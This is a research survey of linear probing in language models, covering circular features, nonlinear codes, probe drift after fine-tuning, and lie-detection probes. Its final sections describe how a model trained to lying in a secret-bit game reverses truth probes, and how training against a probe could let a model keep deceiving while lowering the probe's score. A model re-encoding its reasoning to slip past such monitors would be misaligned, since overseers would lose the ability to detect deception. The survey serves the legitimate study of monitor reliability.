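*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. It used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and grouped dictionary directions that were close together. In both models, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

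They count a feature with two coordinates as two-dimensional only if it is irreducible. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into parts a and b that are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or if it is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, with b always zero in one of them. The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly independent, so they reduce to two ordinary features. A dog's breed, with one direction per breed, is reducible because it is a mixture. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are dependent under any rotation, since knowing one narrows the other to at most two values, and it isn't a mixture, since no straight line contains more than two of its points.

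Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. They fitted a linear map from the main components of the activation to the point (cos θ, sin θ) for the day in the prompt. They then moved the activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended on the point's angle.

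The map in this experiment amounts to two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in that they lie in a plane, and nonlinear only in that representing them takes more than one direction. Linear tools could therefore find and edit the circle.

### What a line can and can't separate

Suppose an activation contains only the circle, with the seven days evenly spaced. A probe that points towards Wednesday gives each day the cosine of its angle from Wednesday. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday −0.22, and the weekend −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Wednesday from the other six days.

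When the days of the week lie in order around a circle, no linear probe can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. It would need a line with Monday and Wednesday on one side and Tuesday and Saturday on the other. But the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Saturday, so the crossing point would have to be on both sides. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly, and the best AUROC is 8/12, or 0.67.

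A line that crosses a circle cuts it into two arcs, so if the days of the week lie on a circle, a linear probe can pick out any unbroken run of days, such as the weekend, but no other set. There are 126 ways to label the seven days "yes" or "no" using both labels, and a linear probe can reproduce 42 of them.

A linear probe can still read more from a circle than it could from a straight line. If the seven days were spaced along a single direction, a probe could only cut between neighbours, which gives 12 of the 126 divisions, and it couldn't isolate Wednesday.

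Real activations also have far more than two dimensions. If the average activations for the seven days span six dimensions instead of two, then for any split of the days into two groups, some linear probe can separate the averages. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are different tokens with different embeddings, so a probe on the whole activation at the day's own token can probably separate even Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. The circle would prevent this only at a point where the model had discarded all other information about the day.

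Noise is a more practical difficulty, because neighbouring values can get similar scores. With n evenly spaced values on a circle of radius 1, the probe for one value scores its neighbours only 1 − cos(2π/n) lower than the value itself. This gap is 0.38 for the days and 0.13 for the months, but it would be 0.002 for a hundred values.

### Spirals and character counts

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. The simplest helix stores a number a as

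(a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10))

In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, the first coordinate gives a number's size and the other two place its last digit on a circle. They propose that language models add a and b by combining their helices into the helix for a + b, much as one would add on a clock face. Their interventions show that the helix affects the models' answers in addition and subtraction.

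A linear probe can read from this helix whether a number is above 50 or whether its last digit is 7, but it can hardly tell odd numbers from even ones. Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so both groups average to its centre, and the equal-means theorem rules out any useful linear readout from the circle. If the network adds a coordinate cos(πa), which is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd, a linear probe can easily tell them apart. So a developer who knows that a model stores numbers on a helix also needs to know which periods the helix contains to determine which questions a probe can answer.

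*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a longer curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents this count on a low-dimensional curved manifold, which is a smooth bent curve or surface in activation space. Each sparse feature in a family covers a stretch of the curve, somewhat like a place cell in an animal's brain, which becomes active at a particular location.

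These features suggest that linear probes would do well here. A sparse autoencoder usually computes each feature as ReLU of a weighted sum, so a feature that is active only for a range of counts is itself a linear probe with a threshold. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication in open models, used linear probes at each layer to find where the character position was easiest to recover. At the last layer, the decision to break the line must be linearly readable because the line break is the next token.

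*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) offers a theory of why such curves form. It shows that the cosine similarity between two representations can encode how far apart the two values are along the manifold. A smooth curve keeps related values close together, which makes broad ranges easy for a linear probe to detect and fine distinctions hard. Linear probes do worst on properties that alternate along the curve, such as whether a count is odd. Few properties that a safety monitor needs alternate in this way, although a property that is natural to the developer can be arbitrary relative to the network's encoding, as with the colours in Othello.

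### The onion code

In the clearest case, ordinary training led a small recurrent network to store information that freshly fitted probes could not recover. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. The network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them. Networks with 64 units repeated 97% of sequences perfectly.

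These small networks store a token's position as a magnitude instead of a direction. In an idealised version from the paper, the state after reading is

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

where x₁ is the vector for the first token, x₂ the vector for the second, and so on. The same token always has the same direction, whatever its position. The first token is the strongest, so the output layer picks it. The network then receives its own output as the next input, subtracts that token from the state, and finds the second token on top. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

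Linear probes recovered about 1% of the sequences from 64-unit networks that received feedback while repeating them, and an ordinary nonlinear probe, a small neural network, recovered 4%. A probe built to remove the tokens one at a time recovered 97%. On networks of the same size without feedback, the linear probe recovered 89% and the nonlinear one 95%, so the failure was not due to a lack of space or data. A developer who had tried only the usual probes might have concluded that the small networks with feedback had forgotten the sequence.

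However, the 1% figure understates what a linear probe can read. It appears to count a sequence only if every token is right, and a probe that got each of six tokens right half the time would pass that test less than 2% of the time. Linear probes can also answer yes-or-no questions about the idealised code surprisingly well. Suppose the 30 token vectors are perpendicular and a probe for "the second token is A" uses A's direction as its weights. It ranks a positive example below a negative one only if the negative example has A in first place and the positive one does not. This happens in (29/30) × (1/30) of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.97. For the ninth token, it would still be 0.79 if there were no noise. The same probe is useless for naming the second token, because the first token always scores higher.

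The networks probably use the onion code because it saves space. Giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take about 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Networks with 1,024 units had enough room for separate linear subspaces and used them, and linear probes recovered 99% of sequences from these subspaces. Csordás and colleagues point out that language models also have to fit a very large number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so similar codes might appear there, but they did not test this. The code suits only tasks that use the stored items in a fixed order. A model that needs to check at any moment whether a statement is true would gain little from storing that information under other layers of the onion.

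### Answers that the output layer can't read

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) seems at first to show nonlinear encoding in much larger models. It examines function vectors, which capture the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples of a task. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf compared this effect with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

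Nadaf tested six models on 12 tasks each. In 10 of the 72 model-task pairs, function vectors steered the model successfully, but the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. A neural network with two layers of weights, fitted to the activations, recovered answers in five of these ten pairs. The clearest example was naming a word's first letter in an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, where the logit lens reached 8% accuracy and the fitted network reached 91%.

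Nadaf describes the information in those five cases as nonlinearly encoded, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The logit lens is linear, but it isn't fitted to the labels. It reads each answer along the fixed direction that the output layer uses, so it would fail if the model had stored the answer along another direction. Nadaf also tried a corrected lens, but the correction could only rescale and shift individual coordinates, so it couldn't undo a rotation. It was also trained to match the final activation, not to predict the answer. A linear probe trained to predict the first letter might have done as well as the neural network.

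In the other five cases, where every decoder failed, the model may not have computed the answer yet. Function vectors worked best in early layers, which left many later layers to compute it. The vector could set the task for those layers before the answer existed anywhere in the model.

### When the probe does the work

Even if a fresh linear probe had failed, a flexible probe's success would have been ambiguous, because a flexible probe can learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, using probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent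 these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorised so well that we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective.

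Control tasks revealed a serious error in Nadaf's experiment. The fitted network's high score on naming an object's colour was weak evidence that the activations contained the colour, because it did at least as well with shuffled labels. Across all six models, the right answer was among its top ten 82% to 88% of the time with real labels and 88% to 99% with shuffled ones. There are only a few common colours, so listing the usual ones is enough to score well. On the first-letter task, the network reached 91% with real labels but only 35% with shuffled ones.

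*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task's random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels using the representation, including bits for the probe's complexity.

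Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control task therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

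A control task with random labels detects memorisation, but a probe could easily pass it by computing a simple rule, such as XOR, from features the network does represent. The nonlinear probe for colours in Othello apparently did this. Its success showed that the colour could be computed from the activation, but not that the network had encoded it.

### Causal tests with unrestricted maps

Interventions seem to avoid this problem, since they test how the network uses a representation. The usual procedure is to map an activation h to new coordinates φ(h), replace one coordinate with its value on another input, map the result back, and run the rest of the network. If the network's answers then change as they would under a proposed algorithm, that is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

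*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ makes the two match perfectly. The main assumptions are that each layer's activation still identifies the input, and that at each layer, every possible output can be reached from some activation. φ can then in effect identify the input from the activation, compute the value the algorithm would have at that step, and write it into a coordinate. The inverse of φ can map back to an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

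Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, after a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi, a model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible φ, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The test is therefore informative only if φ is restricted, but requiring φ to be linear assumes that the encoding is linear, which is the question at issue.

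The dilemma weakens the studies above less than it might seem to. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to edit the circle. Csordás and colleagues needed a nonlinear model of the onion, but they restricted it to one vector for each token and a scale for each position. Using this model to replace a token gave the right new sequence 87% of the time in networks with 64 units, compared with 1% or less for swaps of linear subspaces. When they fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy fell to 21%. A network with random weights would be unlikely to pass such a specific test.

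### Polynomial probes

Lee and Kondor propose a middle ground between linear and arbitrary probes. They require a family of probes to have a limited number of fitted weights, each multiplying a fixed function of the activation. The family must also stay the same when every activation h becomes Ah + c, because two models with identical outputs can differ by such a map at the final layer. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree, with linear probes as the degree 1 case.

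We can then measure how nonlinear an encoding is by the lowest polynomial degree that works. For every N from 2 (XOR) to 8, Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle with alternating labels. Polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than chance, while those of degree N reached 98.5% to 99.5% accuracy. The same rule applies to days of the week arranged in a circle. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most 2k times around the circle, so a linear probe is enough for "is it Wednesday?", where the answer changes twice, but "is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" needs a cubic probe because the answer changes six times.

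A cubic probe has 10 coefficients in the plane of the circle but would have about 11 billion in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Lee and Kondor reduce the number by using products of a few weighted sums. In one synthetic test, the probe had to predict the product of two hidden quantities from a 64-dimensional activation. A probe with one product of weighted sums plus a linear term explained 98.4% of the variance with 196 parameters, while a full quadratic probe has 2,145. The developer still has to guess the right degree and have enough labels to find the right directions.

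Polynomial probes also seem more stable than small neural networks. Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine maps to activations from a small language model and retrained each kind of probe after every map. The standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.004 for the full quadratic probe and 0.188 for a neural network of matching size. A neural network can in principle absorb an affine map into its first layer, so this instability probably came from training the probe.

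The proposal doesn't show whether a network has computed the property. Lee and Kondor recovered degree 2 for XOR and degree 3 for a three-way XOR at every layer they tested in two models, but they fitted the polynomials to the scores of separate probes for each basic property. They would have gotten the same result if the network had never combined the properties. The symmetry behind the theorem holds only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers might need other families.

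### Information that is readable but unused

GPT-2 has circles for days and months as clear as any that Engels and colleagues found, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 calendar arithmetic questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, about as many as it would by guessing. A probe could read the day from GPT-2's circle, but the circle evidently doesn't help the model do the arithmetic. In Mistral and Llama, the same kind of circle does affect the answers.

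A representation can also become useful only later in training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks. Early in training, deleting the subspace that encodes the character count has no effect on predictions. As the counts come to form an ordered curve, the subspace gradually gains influence, and the model begins to place line breaks accurately at about the same time.

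A monitor can work even if the network doesn't use the information the monitor reads. A lie detector, for example, needs only a reliable signal that the model is lying. But information that the network uses is probably a safer basis for a monitor, because further training could weaken or remove an unused signal without raising the loss.

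## Probes that fail while the information stays linearly readable

Drift and ambiguous labels both arise in ordinary training. Either can make a linear probe fail on a property that is still linearly readable, and the failure can look like hiding.

### How drift breaks a frozen probe

Drift can ruin a frozen probe or barely affect it, depending on what moves into the direction that the probe reads. Suppose an activation is (t, z). The first entry is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second reflects the topic of the text and varies much more, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads truth perfectly. Further training then mixes some of the topic into the first entry:

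(t, z) becomes (t + 0.3z, z)

The frozen probe now outputs t + 0.3z. The topic adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, while true and false statements are 2 apart, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.68. A fresh probe with weights (1, −0.3) outputs t + 0.3z − 0.3z = t, so its AUROC returns to 1. The inverse-transpose rule gives the same weights.

The old and new weights are only 17° apart, yet a larger rotation can harm a frozen probe much less. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the class means are three standard deviations apart, rotating the line that joins the means by an angle θ leaves them 3 cos θ standard deviations apart along the frozen probe's direction. At 30°, the probe's AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.97.

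In real models too, the angle by which a direction rotates poorly predicts whether an old probe will fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied safety probes from base models to later versions of the same models. In four versions trained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs), the safety direction had rotated by 30° to 35°, but the old probes' AUROCs changed by −0.011 to +0.010.

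All of this can happen without a probe in the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that a loss penalising a frozen probe's score can also push harmful examples across that probe's boundary.

### Frozen probes after routine updates

Duan measured how often ordinary updates break frozen probes in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan fitted probes for four properties of a prompt at six layers, each on five different samples of the training data, and then applied up to twelve updates to each model. This gave 2,520 cells, each a single probe tested on one updated model.

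Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm. Depending on the method, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cells, and it never ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed, did much more harm. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of these cells, or 54% for adapters trained on a quantized model, and about 14% ended below 0.70. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to leave the model's outputs unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can move the activations freely.

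The four properties also differed widely. This table combines all the updates:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
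| Unsafe, as opposed to only looking unsafe | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

The probes for personal information started weakest, so they had the least room to fall before reaching 0.70. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the directions these probes read. But safety fine-tuning barely affected the probes in the last row, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

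The percentages are less certain than 2,520 cells suggest, because they come from two models and a few adapters. The benchmark counts merging an adapter into the weights as a separate update, but this gave almost the same results as running the adapter unmerged. None of the probes was a lie detector.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirmed that safety fine-tuning harms frozen probes much more than quantization does. It also tested probes that describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference activations. These similarities can stay the same if the references move along with the other activations. With these probes, the average loss for Qwen2.5-7B was at most 1.2 percentage points.

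### Repairing a frozen probe

In 42 cells, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so the property was usually still linearly readable.

Duan also repaired frozen probes without any labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. If the map is A, the probe's score is

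w·(Ah) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b

which is itself a linear probe on the new activation h. A successful repair therefore proves that the property is still linearly decodable.

Of the 216 cells in this test, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all 111. The criterion was lenient: a cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. But the most fragile probes recovered almost completely. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

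Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* examines what kind of shift in the activations makes probes fail. The affine maps mentioned earlier, fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes from near chance in all nine cases, including transfers between models trained from different random seeds. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or mixing the activations along 16 to 64 directions, as in the example with truth and topic.

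### When fresh probes lose accuracy too

Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all of its lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. Their prompts assigned tasks to several entities, and they used a probe to identify which task belonged to the entity in the question. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. With probes refitted at each stage, accuracy fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

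Here, ordinary training made a property harder for fresh linear probes to read, which is more relevant to hiding than anything in Duan's results. But the model may have retained less of the information. In a test with ten assignments, its own accuracy fell from 59% to 51%, although a refitted probe showed no clear trend in that test. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the gap between frozen and refitted probes doesn't show whether the information moved or was lost. If a nonlinear probe had recovered the missing accuracy, that would have been evidence of hiding, but they report no such test.

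Where a probe reads in the text may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using probes for a text's authorship. Probes transferred between versions with little loss at the tokens of the text, but less well where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, on at least one set of texts, probes fitted and tested on the post-trained version also did worse at the last position than probes fitted and tested on the base model. A monitor that reads the prompt may therefore need replacing less often than one that reads the answer.

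Information that the output no longer needs can also fade slowly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several equivalent expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those expansions. The models quickly stopped producing the omitted expansions but could still interpret them in context. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training, as noise in the weight updates accumulated. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the behaviour disappears but quadruples the time until the representation does. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language.

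Some training objectives erase content directly. Dingeto used pairs of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. To make activations easier to describe, Dingeto added a loss that pulled each activation h towards its reconstruction. In the simplest case, the reconstruction is Ph, where P keeps some directions and discards the rest. The loss |h − Ph|² is then smallest when the part of h that P discards is zero.

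Newly trained linear probes lost accuracy at every strength of this loss, although the model predicted text as well as before. The probes could have failed because the information was erased or because it was encoded nonlinearly. Erasure is more likely, because the loss shrinks everything the reconstruction omits, whatever its form. This wasn't ordinary training in the sense used here, since the objective depended on models that read the activations.

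### Training a model to stay readable

Dingeto also tried the opposite approach, adding linear classifiers, or heads, that train together with the model. The heads read a middle layer and predict chosen facts about the text, and training minimises

prediction loss + weight × heads' loss

so the model learns to keep those facts linearly readable. Dingeto measured the result with independent fresh probes, in case the heads and the model had developed a code that only the heads could read.

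In a small model trained on made-up stories, newly trained probes could read all the chosen facts, and the prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (natural-log units). Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with heads that predicted which of 64 common words had occurred recently. New probes for these words reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. The prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is equivalent to about 1% higher perplexity and too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% higher perplexity.

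The benefit didn't last once Dingeto removed the heads. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the AUROC of fresh probes had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84. After 2,000 steps it was about 0.80, close to that of the model that never had heads. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step instead kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

So next-token training doesn't preserve linear readability for its own sake. Linear probes can't show whether the model dropped the extra information or encoded it differently, but dropping it seems the simpler explanation for facts that barely help with prediction. The heads also helped only with the chosen words, and probes for other words did no better than in the control model, so a developer has to decide in advance what to keep readable.

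### Labels with two meanings

Ambiguous labels can make even a newly trained probe fail. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the basis for the toy network's switch game, the system prompt gives the model a bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. The two letters that stand for 0 and 1 are chosen at random for each prompt, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting which letter comes next.

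Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and with penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. The trained model lied to rivals every time. On rivals at the final layer, probes fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006, and probes fitted on both groups had an AUROC of 1.000. These figures, mentioned earlier, are averages over three such training runs.

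With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical labels, so a probe fitted to either gets the same weights. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Take any two rival conversations, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. As a truth detector, the probe ranks them correctly if the first scores higher. As a detector of the prescribed answer, it ranks them correctly if the second does. Exactly one of these is right, and a tie counts as half for each, so averaging over all pairs gives

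AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

The probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore has one of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Reversing the probe's sign would make it right for rivals but wrong for allies. The true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so no weighted sum of those two features can recover it for both groups. The probe fitted on both groups must have used something else in the activation that carries the true bit. In most of the models Jayabahu tested, the probe fitted on allies also worked on rivals in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones, where the answer may have had more influence on the activations.

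Ambiguous labels don't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value. Probes fitted only on allies still reached AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on these models.

Refitting can even make a probe worse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts about deceiving rivals, without changing its weights. A probe fitted on allies under one prompt and then frozen scored at least 0.875 on rivals under each of the other fourteen. Probes refitted on allies under each prompt scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. Under the prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986, although both were perfect on new conversations with allies. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes might have concluded that certain prompts made the model hide the truth.

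Jayabahu cautions that the main result doesn't isolate the effect of clearer labels, because the probes fitted on both groups had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies. A developer may have no labelled lies from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes fitted on both groups then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests the model computed the bit and stored it linearly. But the model in that test was instructed to lie, and three attempts to train the behaviour by reward failed.

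Jayabahu also cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning with no probe in the objective. Ambiguous labels could produce a below-chance score like this, but Jayabahu didn't test whether they did.

### Directions that flip within a conversation

A direction can change its meaning without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. After that, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. In ordinary conversation, the factual answer is also the one the model should give, so this probe's labels were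 ambiguous too.

Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to separate the two meanings. The new probe still failed in longer conversations. After a conversation in which the model had made increasingly strange claims about chakras, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, but it still worked on general science questions. The model's own accuracy changed in the same way, falling from 78% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

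In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's ratings flipped back and forth with the side the model was taking. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. The effect was much weaker for stories that were clearly fiction, and for conversations in the smallest model they tested. They used only a few conversations, but a lie detector could fail badly in conversations like these. A reversed rating still carries information about the facts, but the developer would have to know when to reverse it back.

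Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes when they prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The model stayed in character, but truth probe scores changed little on false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. Part of the difference may be that Llama was instructed to play a role, whereas the model in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations had apparently already made the claims itself.

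Some fine-tuning had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on harmful examples that made them broadly misaligned, and this rotated the truth direction in Llama by about 55°. They fitted new probes to account for the rotation, but harmful false claims still moved towards the true side. Claims about historical evils moved 28% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones. The rotation can't explain this shift, so the model's representation of these claims had probably changed too.

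*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how far added context turns a model's truth direction. In four models, the directions with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers and became much more similar in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle between them stayed roughly constant or grew again, and it was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. A frozen truth probe is probably safest in the middle layers, where probes were also often the most accurate.

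### Interpreting a failure in a deployed monitor

A sharp drop in a frozen probe's AUROC after fine-tuning is weak evidence of hiding. In Duan's tests, AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in about half of the cells with adapters, and newly trained probes usually recovered the lost AUROC. Even if hiding always caused such a drop, seeing one would only about double the odds of hiding, raising a developer's estimate from 1% to about 2%.

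The failure still matters for a monitor in use, whatever its cause, because the monitor misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones until somebody notices. AUROC can also understate the problem. The median AUROC of Duan's high-stakes probes fell by only 0.014, but their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

Shire and Kim found an even larger mismatch in 18 tests on public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept that threshold after the update. In the worst case, the probe then flagged 15.1% of harmless prompts, although no AUROC in the 18 tests changed by more than 0.006. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause this increase.

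Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the intended false-alarm rate in all nine tests of the study's first phase and required no new labels. Developers may need to reset the threshold even after realigning the activations. With one type of map, realignment preserved the AUROC, but the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

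## Using a probe's score as a training loss

Routine updates can break a probe by accident. A developer can also deliberately train a model to lower a probe's score. If the probe detects lies, the developer hopes this training will make the model more honest. But the model may instead keep lying in a way the probe misses, leaving the developer with a dishonest model and no working monitor.

### Three ways to lower the score

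A network can lower a probe's score by shifting its activations without changing its behaviour, by changing its behaviour so that there is less to detect, or by re-encoding the probed property nonlinearly. Only nonlinear re-encoding would hide the property from newly trained linear probes.

Because the gradient of the score w·h + b with respect to h is w, the shortest change u to an activation that lowers the score by an amount s is

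u = −(s/|w|²)w

and a move in any other direction has to be longer. The nearest route is therefore a shift along −w. The gradient is also the same for every activation, whatever the text is about. If all activations move by the same u, both class means move by u and stay as far apart as before. By the equal-means theorem, a fresh linear probe then still works. Even the old weights still work, and the developer only has to raise b by s.

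Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 + score), which is zero for any score of −1 or below. If harmful responses score 2 and harmless ones score −2, a shift that lowers every score by 3 brings them to −1 and −5. The loss is now zero and the probe no longer flags anything, although it still ranks every harmful response above every harmless one. The gradient is also zero, so if the probe is frozen, the loss no longer pushes the model towards a more complicated encoding.

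Training changes a network's weights, so the shortest move in activation space isn't necessarily the easiest one to learn. A constant shift should still be easy to learn because it doesn't depend on the input. Re-encoding looks much harder. The network would have to equalise the class means in every direction while keeping the information in another form, and any later layers that use the property would have to learn to decode the new form.

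### Why refitting could favour re-encoding

Some safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" because it might ruin the tools that developers need to audit a model. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on such training but worries about refitting the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps. Nanda expects this to produce models whose representations are hard to probe. If the probe stays frozen during training, the developer could probably just fit a new one afterwards.

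Refitting the probe prevents the easiest ways of lowering the score. If the activations shift, the new probe has a new b, and if the property moves to another direction, the new probe has new weights. Only a real change in behaviour, or changes that every linear probe would miss, can lower the score for long.

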